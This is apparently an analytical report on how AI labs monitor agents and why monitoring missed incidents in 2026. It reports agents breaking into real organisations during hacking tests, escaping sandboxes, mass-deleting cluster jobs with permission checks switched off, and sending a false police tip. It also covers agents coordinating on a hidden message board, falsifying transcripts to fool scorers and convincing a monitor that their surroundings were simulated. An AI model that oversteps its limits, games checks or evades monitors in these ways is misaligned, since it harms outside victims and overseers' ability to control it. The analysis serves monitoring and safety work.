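|---|---|
| The monitor reads the exchanges | 100,000 |
| It flags 1% | 1,000 |
| The second stage removes 95% of the flags | 50 |

If the monitor instead checked a million exchanges, 500 cases would pass the filter, and researchers with time to read 50 would see one in ten. The ranking of those cases would then matter more than any earlier step. In practice, one problematic session can trigger many flags, so the number of separate cases would be lower.

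Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 exchanges are truly bad. At a recall of 87%, the monitor flags about 9 of them, so about 1 flag in 115 is real. If the second stage keeps four in five of the real ones, about 7 of the 50 transcripts are worth the researchers' attention. The second stage loses one or two real cases but spares the researchers 950 flags, nearly all of them false.

A second stage this strict also lets Anthropic use a more sensitive monitor. Early in Mythos Preview's internal use, the prompt-reading monitor gave its verdict without reasoning first, and it flagged 0.3% of traffic. After Anthropic had it reason first, it flagged 1%, and its recall on the internal test set rose from 81% to 87%. Some of the rise in flags may have come from changes in how staff used the model. In the invented week, the newer monitor would raise 700 more flags and catch, on average, 0.6 more bad exchanges.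 At five minutes per flag, people would need 58 hours to check the extra flags, but the second stage leaves only 35 extra cases.

Reviewing 50 transcripts a week at half an hour each takes 25 hours, which is close to the estimate for OpenAI's 46 moderate alerts. But half an hour isn't long enough to read a long session in full. A session of 200,000 tokens would be roughly 150,000 words if it were ordinary English, or about ten hours of reading. Researchers therefore have to rely on the summaries to decide where to look, and a summary that leaves out the bad action has nearly the same effect as a missed flag.

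### Flags that never reached a reader

Anthropic tested the second stage by planting the five transcripts from its internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the pipeline surfaced four. If that rate holds, the monitor's 87% recall falls to about 70% when the second stage is included. With a 25% sample, the chance of catching a single occurrence then drops from 22% to 17%, and the chance of catching at least one of ten occurrences drops from 91% to 85%.

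Five transcripts are far too few to rely on, since a result of 4 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 38% to 96%. Anthropic calls the test simple and did not run a similar one for the completion-only monitor's second stage. It also updates the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall. A new filter that removes a common false positive could also remove a real problem that looks similar, and the April result would then no longer apply to the system in use.

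During real work, Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged exchanges in both cases, but the pipeline brought neither case to a researcher. Sampling and first-stage recall had both worked, so the cases were lost in the second stage.

Anthropic thinks the likely cause was the second stage's emphasis on the gravest risks. The April document concentrates on six ways a model could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself out of the company's control, and it explicitly excludes honest mistakes. A filter that looks for signs of these dangers is unlikely to keep an accidental deletion, which destroys colleagues' work but doesn't bring a model any closer to escaping. When researchers have time for only 50 cases, a hint of sabotage will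 rank above an obvious accident.

This order of priority makes sense for a team whose job is to detect sabotage, but it becomes a problem when the company also relies on the same pipeline to find ordinary damage. Anthropic says that the deletions clearly went against what users intended and that it would like the pipeline to surface such cases. A separate route would probably work better than changing the ranking. Software could send destructive accidents to whoever runs the cluster, who can judge them faster than a control researcher and has more reason to care.

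The pipeline found several of the most important dangerous actions during Mythos Preview's internal use. It also found several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

Staff may also drop cases after reading them. They use the company's internal Slack to report strange behaviour, then decide how much effort to spend on it. They are less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to a major incident, so they may again give low priority to an accident that got past the automatic filter. Anthropic has not evaluated how well these investigations work. In a separate system that vets training tasks, reviewers sometimes dismissed justified flags as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in training for longer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

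Staff could check the second stage with little effort by reading a random sample of the flags it discards. In the invented week there are 950 of these. Suppose 10 of them are accidents that staff would want to know about. A researcher who read 20 discarded flags a week would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of the accidents in any given week, and an 88% chance over ten such weeks.

Reviewing discarded flags can uncover only behavior that a monitor flagged. Anthropic's random 0.02% sample has the same limitation, because a model reads it and people see only what the model flags. If researchers chose five of the 50 weekly transcripts at random, regardless of flags, they would read 260 such transcripts a year. A behavior that appeared in 1% of sessions would probably turn up in two or three of them.

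Anthropic did something like this for the separate monitors that watch its training runs and for the scoring of an automated behaviour test. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. They did not find many important misses. That is mildly reassuring about how the models judge transcripts, but at five minutes each, tens of hours covers only a few hundred transcripts. Even if 200 random transcripts contained no misses, the true share of transcripts with misses could still be as high as 1.5%.

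### Coverage since April

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on the same monitoring. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same sampling rates as in April. The prompt-reading monitor was now using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the 0.02% sample of remaining traffic was running inconsistently. Researchers were still reading about 50 transcripts a week.

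Roughly half of the tokens from agent tools now reached the prompt-reading monitor at some point. The April figure was a share of prompts rather than tokens (a majority of those from the most common tools), so comparing the two doesn't show whether coverage rose or fell.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes an agent that neither monitor could have caught, because the company's logs and offline monitoring did not cover the AI use of the employee running it. The employee gave the agent a loosely defined task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out about the agents because of the deletion.

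A better second stage could have helped with the two deletions in April, but in this case the sampling rate was zero, so even a perfect monitor could not have flagged the incident. The missing record also made the incident harder to understand. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the permission checks.

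On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use involving its frontier models. It gave no sampling rates for the added traffic, although under the formula the chance of noticing an incident depends heavily on them. If Anthropic put the new traffic in the 0.2% class, most single incidents there would still go unnoticed. The company is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. These could help more than a higher sampling rate, because they would deal with setups like the one on the cluster before an agent starts work.

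Outsiders have had little chance to test the current system. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August arguments in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, but they worked only from the report and call their review relatively lightweight. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved seriously, because it discovered intrusions that occurred during evaluations only when it went back through old records. Offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations, so those intrusions are evidence of a gap in coverage but provide little information about the monitors' recall. The gap matters just as much as recall, though, in judging whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehavior.

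In its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to move towards what it calls "eyes on everything" in its internal AI development by 1 January 2027. It plans to keep comprehensive central records of all critical development work and have AI analyse them for security threats and concerning behaviour by both people and models. A monitor with 87% recall that checked every exchange would have an 87% chance of flagging a single bad one, instead of 22%.

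Wider coverage would also give the same researchers more flags to review. If the 100,000 exchanges in the invented week are a 25% sample, reading all 400,000 would raise about 4,000 flags, and 200 cases would remain after the second stage. Many would be repeated flags from the same sessions, which software could merge. If they were all separate cases, Anthropic would need four times as much reading time, or a second stage that removed almost 99% of the flags instead of 95%. A stricter filter would take little human time, but it could discard more accidents like the two mass deletions.

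## The evaluation incidents of 2026: what partial checking missed

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that its offline monitoring didn't cover. In these evaluations, Claude has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic began searching its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. By the next day, it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation instead. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 runs and found intrusions in six, four of which involved the same organisation.

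A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, left Claude with internet access after Anthropic had told it that it had none. Neither company knew about the open connection. The earliest of the three intrusions dated from April and went undetected for about three months, which members of the US Congress called troubling in a letter released by the Office of Representative Casar. The two victims that Anthropic was initially able to reach hadn't noticed anything either. An outside check did catch a malicious package that Claude had uploaded to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it, and the removal didn't lead anyone back to Anthropic.

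### What a random sample would have found

Anthropic admitted in August that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It gave no sampling rate, though no affordable rate would have been likely to find these intrusions. If each had taken place in a single run, a 1% sample would have had a 3% chance of including any of the three, and a 10% sample a 27% chance. The four runs against one organisation improve the odds somewhat:

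| Share of runs sampled | Chance of including any of three runs | Chance of including any of the actual six | Chance of including all three intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 6% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% | 23% |

Anthropic would have had to review 39% of the runs, or about 55,000, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. The reviewer would also have had to recognise the intrusion in a record of ten or more hours of the agent's work. If reviewers recognised 80% of the intrusions in the runs they checked, a 10% sample's chance of catching any of the six would fall from 47% to 39%.

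A sample would have been much better at finding the open connection. If 1,000 of the runs had working internet access, a 1% sample would include about ten of them, and a reviewer would need only one to learn that the environment wasn't sealed. Anthropic's July search similarly looked for evidence that Claude could reach the internet from environments that should have been closed.

### The intrusion outside the search

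The 141,006 runs did not include every run with internet access. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set. Staff came across this set in August while gathering records for METR's planned independent investigation. It contained a fourth intrusion, which no review of the 141,006 runs could have found. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

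Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for closer review. Reading these would have taken people 1.5 million hours at ten minutes each. The search found the four known intrusions and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about those four when it designed the search. Even if they had been a random selection of all intrusions, finding four out of four would be compatible with a search that catches only about half of them.

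### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, five days before Anthropic's review began, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

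The tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent the tip, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The agent was supposed to have internet access for this task, so searching for unexpected connections would have been a poor way to find the tip. A rule that blocked form submissions, or sent them to a person, would have stopped it. Such a rule is easy to write, but the people who drew up the list of forbidden actions evidently didn't think of it. Reading a sample of runs early in the test could have given them the idea. If the agent submitted a form in 1 run in 100, a random sample of 300 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one submission.

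Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes the tip and other actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms on another government site when it should have stopped before submitting them. In other cases, Claude ran commands on outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the intrusions.

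### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face was different because staff had seen signs of trouble well before it happened, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Around 26 May, an internal team observed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a shared software store as a message board. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were again using the store to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

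The store crashed on 4 July, and an alert the next day led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let cybersecurity evaluations resume on 7 July. Agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents hadn't realised that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered.

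Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its security software, which uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise, flagged the intrusion after linking several signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but doesn't identify who was running it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

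On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity on the company's research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they established that the two companies were probably looking at the same incident. This was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and 55 days after the observation in May. The actions that set off the alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the attack back to it.

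Random sampling would probably have found the agents' message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, 4% used the board, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one from an agent that used it. The messages began on 8 July, so someone reading a sample of that size each day could have found the board before the break-in if the sample included runs still in progress.

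Reviewers could have done even better by concentrating on agents that were stuck. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Anthropic's intrusions also included cases where Claude couldn't reach its intended target. Repeated failure is therefore a promising reason to check a run more often, and software can detect it without interpreting the agent's actions. However, OpenAI calculated the 93% figure afterwards, and the pattern may be weaker in ordinary work.

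Anyone who reads transcripts has to trust that they are accurate. METR found that, to fool the scoring software, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring software or monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a separate record, which is a good reason to keep one that the agent can't reach. METR's investigation didn't cover how OpenAI had detected and handled the incident, so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

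### How the UK institute found its incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own incident after three days. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the behaviour started on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

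AISI had run one security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the agent also created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Ten of the 122 runs were bad, so a random sample of ten would have had a 59% chance of including at least one. In Anthropic's evaluations, where about 1 run in 23,500 contained an intrusion, a sample of the same size would have had a 0.04% chance. But reading the ten transcripts would have helped only while the evaluation was running, and AISI had no monitoring designed to catch problems during a run.

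AISI was also fortunate that the agent used Tor, which is unusual on a research network and which AISI's monitoring detected. An agent that sent the same code and messages through an ordinary connection might have continued until the evaluation ended. AISI has since begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### Warnings that people set aside

In June, OpenAI's on-call staff received a true alert and correctly traced it to the evaluation, but they underestimated what the agents might do next, a mistake that better detection alone couldn't have prevented. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so a network scan may have looked like the test working as intended.

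At Anthropic, reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. If a flaw in an environment lets the model earn rewards by cheating, training can teach it to cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and people decided whether each flag was justified. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and the flawed ones that reviewers wrongly cleared stayed in training.

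A wrongly dismissed flag has the same effect as a miss by the monitor. Reviewers can easily get into the habit of dismissing flags when most of them are false. If only 8% are real, as in the first section's example, a reviewer who dismisses every flag without looking is right 92% of the time.

That excuse probably doesn't apply to the training environments. In April, Anthropic froze changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them. If 10% really were flawed, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would be right in two flags out of three, so a reviewer should have needed a good reason to dismiss one. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags. It could also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed flags to measure how often reviewers dismiss them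 wrongly.

To see how much harm such environments could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree, but the company suspects that flawed environments contributed to the real incidents. The experiment used a far higher concentration of flawed environments than normal training does, so it can't show how much damage a few wrongly dismissed flags would do.

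### Block the action, end the task, call a person

In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier that monitors its internal evaluations in real time. It flags attempts to escape or aggressively probe the test environment, as well as unexpected internet access, then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and deployed a similar classifier in most of them. Anthropic modified this version to avoid rewarding models for evading it, a risk whenever a model trains under a monitor.

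Ending the task at the first block gives more protection than letting the agent try something else, as Claude Code's auto mode does. In auto mode, the chance that at least one of three dangerous attempts gets through is 43%. If auto mode ended the task at the first block, that chance would fall to 17%, because the agent would get a second attempt only if its first one succeeded.

The drawback is that one false alarm ends the whole run. At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, an evaluation with 500 harmless actions would have an 87% chance of ending because of a false alarm. To keep that chance below 5%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. A classifier that looks only for escapes and unexpected connections might achieve that, since few harmless actions resemble either, but Anthropic hasn't given a false-positive rate for it.

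Anthropic has tested several of its monitors on the three intrusions it disclosed in July:

| Monitor | Result on the three intrusions |
|---|---|
| New real-time monitors | Catch such behaviour "reliably" |
| Security classifiers in a released model, Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode's classifier | Would have blocked two |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Caught two |

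The offline monitors missed Claude Mythos 5's intrusion, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the three. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. To prevent this kind of mistake, Anthropic had kept the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier, but it still missed one of the three cases. An evaluation monitor needs its own information about what is real, such as a list of the systems that belong to the test. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise.

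These results are weak evidence about future incidents. Three out of three is compatible with a recall as low as 44%, and Anthropic already knew what had happened when it ran the tests. Hindsight also weakens OpenAI's evidence. The company says that the monitor it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but acknowledges that hindsight has made it better at recognising this kind of behaviour. An earlier page would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they had an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the evaluation continue. The monitor is therefore no more important than the rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

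The incident of 20 September is better evidence, because nobody staged it and OpenAI's monitor detected the agent's internet access within 15 minutes. This is a single case, but similar activity in May and June had continued for weeks.

Anthropic seems unsure how far to trust its own monitoring. In October it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", meaning the lesser incidents such as the police tip. This is consistent with its claim about the real-time monitors, which concerned intrusions. A false statement in a web form looks very different from an escape, so a classifier designed to detect escapes may well miss it.

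### Why the tests counted as low-risk

Actions inside a sandbox normally belong in the lowest risk tier, along with the furniture shop's refund calculations. Anthropic writes that a test environment with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". The company has since acknowledged that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

If that layer failed, almost everything else about the evaluations made harm more likely. The agents were skilled at hacking and had been told to attack something, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses in released products to measure what the models could do. A risk score that assumed a sealed environment would have rated the runs harmless, but without that assumption they would have been among the riskiest things the company did with its models. They received less monitoring than the coding agents its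 staff used every day.

When a run is placed in a low-risk tier because its environment is supposed to be cut off from the internet, someone has to check that it is. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model look for ways out of the environment under close supervision. A one-second test of whether a machine can reach the internet, repeated before each of the 141,006 runs, would have taken about 39 hours of computer time and almost no human time, and it could have revealed the open connection in January.

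The same test wouldn't have protected OpenAI, because its environment had no direct internet connection and the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Catching that kind of failure requires monitoring what agents do, even in environments that have passed every check.

AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download the tools they needed. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. A risk tier can therefore become outdated even when the environment stays the same, so the arrival of a more capable model should itself trigger a new assessment. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for an evaluation instead of granting it by default.

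## Experiments on when to hand a decision to a person

Risk tiers still send people many actions that the agent got right. Escalating only the actions that are likely to be wrong would save reviewers' time, but someone has to estimate how likely a mistake is and decide how much risk is acceptable. Researchers have tested ways of doing this, mostly on simple predictions with known answers, such as whether a hotel guest will cancel.

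### The cost threshold

Let $e$ be the chance that the agent's next action is a mistake, $C$ the cost of that mistake, and $c$ the cost of a person's time to review the action. Acting without review costs $eC$ on average, while a review costs $c$ whether or not the agent was right. If the reviewer spots every mistake, escalation is cheaper when

$$e > \frac{c}{C}.$$

If a mistake costs 200 dollars and a review costs 10, the agent should escalate when the chance of a mistake is above 5%. At 3%, acting alone costs 6 dollars on average, which is less than a review. At 10%, it costs 20 dollars, twice the price of a review.

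If a reviewer catches only a share $q$ of mistakes, a review prevents $eqC$ of expected damage and the threshold rises to $c/(qC)$. A reviewer who catches half of all mistakes raises it from 5% to 10%. At 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught, the threshold would be 37%. Sending borderline cases to a reviewer who approves nearly everything therefore has little benefit.

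The threshold also falls as the possible damage grows. If a mistake would cost 20,000 dollars, the agent should escalate when the chance of error is above 1 in 2,000. Nobody can estimate an agent's error rate on a single action that precisely, so a fixed rule that always sends such actions to a person is safer. The calculation is more useful for frequent decisions with moderate costs, where past cases show how often the agent is wrong.

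*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested when to hand the routing of support tickets to a person, using a public collection of 47,837 IT tickets in eight categories. It assumed that a wrong route costs five times as much as having a person sort the ticket, so a ticket should go to a person when the chance of error exceeds 20%. A simple statistical classifier misrouted 15.3% of test tickets when it routed them all. When it passed its least certain tickets to a person, it misrouted 3.5% of all test tickets, and the average cost per ticket fell by 38%. These figures imply that people sorted about 30% of the tickets, and that the classifier would have misrouted about four in ten of those.

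The formula required the classifier to escalate whenever its confidence was below 80%, but a cut-off of 60% gave the lowest cost on past tickets. The classifier was probably right more often than its confidence scores suggested. An operator therefore has to check the scores against real outcomes before using them in the formula.

### Self-assessed confidence as a trigger

Language models can state their confidence, but the number they give may contain no information. In Gupta's tests, GPT-4o-mini gave a confidence of 100% on every ticket when its prompt included examples, and it was right on 46% of them. Because every answer had the same score, no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Gupta corrected the scores using past results, but this only changed every 100% to 48%. After the same correction, seven of the eight language-model setups escalated every ticket. The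 models were small or old and had at most 24 examples to learn from, compared with 33,486 for the statistical classifier, so their low accuracy is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied the decision to escalate more directly. They asked eight models from four families to predict recorded human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received a loan. By varying the hint, the researchers could find the accuracy at which each model escalated half of its decisions.

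| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Cost ratio at which this is the right threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

The last column is calculated from the formula and gives the cost of a mistake divided by the cost of a review. The researchers had not yet told the models either cost, so only the two thresholds above 100% were strictly wrong. Those two come from extending a fitted line and mean that the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. In the example with a ratio of 20, the first six models would all escalate too little. A company that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano would get many more escalations without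 changing its instructions. Model size did not predict caution, since the larger model was more cautious in the Qwen pair but less cautious in the GPT pair.

An agent that follows the right threshold still makes costly choices if it misjudges its own accuracy. Suppose a mistake costs 200 dollars and a review costs 10, so the agent should act without review only when it is at least 95% sure. If it overestimates its accuracy by 10 points, it will act when its true accuracy is 86%. Its mistakes will then cost an average of 28 dollars per action, nearly three times the price of a review. An agent that underestimates its accuracy by 10 points is never more than 90% sure, so it escalates everything, including actions it always gets right.

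Both errors were common. To infer a model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and compared the model's escalation rate with its rates at known accuracies. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates under individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

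The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, which puts the threshold at 75% accuracy. They counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No information about costs | 62% | 65% |
| Told the costs | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning before deciding | 62% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 87% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation helped even more. The model made almost no errors when the prompt included the accuracy figure it needed, even on film preferences, which weren't part of its training. But the training didn't teach it to estimate how often it was wrong. Without the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of 4 it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

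A deployed agent doesn't normally get such a figure either. An operator could supply one from its own records, such as the share of similar tasks that earlier runs completed correctly. This would help with routine work but not with new kinds of task, which have no record.

Confidence is also a poor trigger for handing a decision to a person when the agent lacks a fact it doesn't know it needs. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, most out-of-scope actions broke a rule the agent had never seen. For example, an agent may be sure, and right, that the user wants old files deleted, but still delete files that belong to a colleague.

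### Ranking under a review budget

The cost threshold doesn't limit the number of escalations. If 2% of 100,000 weekly actions exceed it, reviewers get 2,000 cases a week. At five minutes each, these take about 167 hours. A reviewer with 40 hours can handle only 480, so someone has to choose which cases to review. Some will also have to wait if many arrive at once.

Checking the actions most likely to be wrong first can waste a reviewer's time, because the reviewer may be unable to do anything useful about some of them. For example, the furniture shop's agent might propose deleting a customer record as a duplicate, with a 30% chance of a mistake that would cost £100. The reviewer sees only two similar names, takes five minutes and catches one mistake in ten. The expected saving is £3, or 60p a minute. The agent might also propose a £60 refund, with a 10% chance that it has picked the wrong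 order. The reviewer can compare the order numbers in a minute and catches nine mistakes in ten, for an expected saving of £5.40 a minute. The refund should be checked first, even though a mistake there is less likely and would cost less.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a ranking of this kind. They multiplied the estimated chance that an answer was wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and by how much the error mattered, then divided by the cost of the review, which they set equal for all answers. They used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, 360 of them deliberately wrong. The budget allowed 144 answers to be reviewed.

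The new ranking left 60.0% of wrong answers unreviewed, compared with 60.5% when the researchers ranked by risk alone. Neither could have done much better, because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of 360 wrong answers. But the new ranking selected about 102 wrong answers that a simple rule could correct from the available evidence, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk alone.

However, the new ranking gave priority to wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, and in one run it left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. When the researchers weighted errors by severity, 67% of the harm remained unreviewed under the new ranking, compared with 55% under ranking by risk alone.

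The benefit also depended on how common errors were. When 20% of answers were wrong, the new ranking reduced the share of wrong answers left unreviewed from 28% to 21%. When 5% were wrong, both rankings left about 16% of the wrong answers unreviewed, although the new one still selected more correctable errors. Mistakes by agents are often much rarer than 5%. The researchers also set the scores for ease of correction by hand, and raising them by 0.2 eliminated the advantage.

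Park and colleagues counted a review as useful only if it led to a corrected answer. This measure suits reviews after the fact, when someone has to repair the damage. A reviewer at a gate can refuse a suspicious action without knowing how to fix it, so the near tie in wrong answers reviewed is more relevant to gates. No people took part, so the experiment can't show which errors a reviewer would have caught.

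Two agents with nearly the same accuracy may also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. A likely explanation is that the second system's low-confidence answers were more often the ones it got wrong.

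### Asking about part of a decision

A person doesn't always have to judge the whole case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, used a language model to score papers submitted to a machine-learning conference on ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity. They then calculated which aspects a human reviewer should also judge. In its simplest form, their rule is

$$\text{value of asking about an aspect} = \beta^2 \times v,$$

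where $v$ is the variation in human judgments that the model's scores fail to predict, and $\beta$ is how strongly that remaining variation affects the paper's overall score. If a model scores every paper one point too high for clarity, asking a person about clarity adds nothing, because software can subtract the point. If it gives every paper the same score for novelty, a person's view is valuable, provided novelty matters to the outcome.

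The researchers tested this on 3,408 papers from 2019 and 2021. They predicted each paper's average reviewer score on a ten-point scale and measured the average error. The error was about 0.70 with GPT-5-mini's scores alone and 0.48 with human judgments on all ten aspects. Combining the model's scores with human judgments on three aspects did equally well. With two other models, human judgments on three aspects brought the error within 0.013 of that of the full human review.

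The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. A fixed instruction to ask about those three would have worked just as well, so the calculation was useful mainly for finding them. Other plausible methods did worse. Asking about the aspects on which the model and the human were likely to disagree most, for example, increased the error by 0.08 to 0.14 when people judged two aspects.

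The same approach could reduce the work of reviewing an agent. If a user asks for old branches to be deleted, a person may only need to say which branches the user meant, while software checks the command. However, the rule overlooks aspects that rarely matter. It never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it, and it would overlook a rare but disastrous action just as easily. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such aspects, and found that adding ethics to the selection barely changed the error. They also recommend that people fully review a random share of cases.

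The results are probably optimistic because a language model extracted the human judgments from the same reviews that supplied the scores to be predicted. When the researchers took the judgments from one reviewer and the scores from the others, three aspects still provided 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten gave. They don't claim that judging only three aspects saves hours, since a reviewer has to read the paper anyway. Similarly, a person asked one question about a long agent session may still have to read the session to answer it.

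### A reviewer who tires

The cost threshold also assumes that each review is as good as the last. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer's reliability on the $n$th review is

$$r(n) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, n - 25)\bigr).$$

Reliability is 90% at the 30th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

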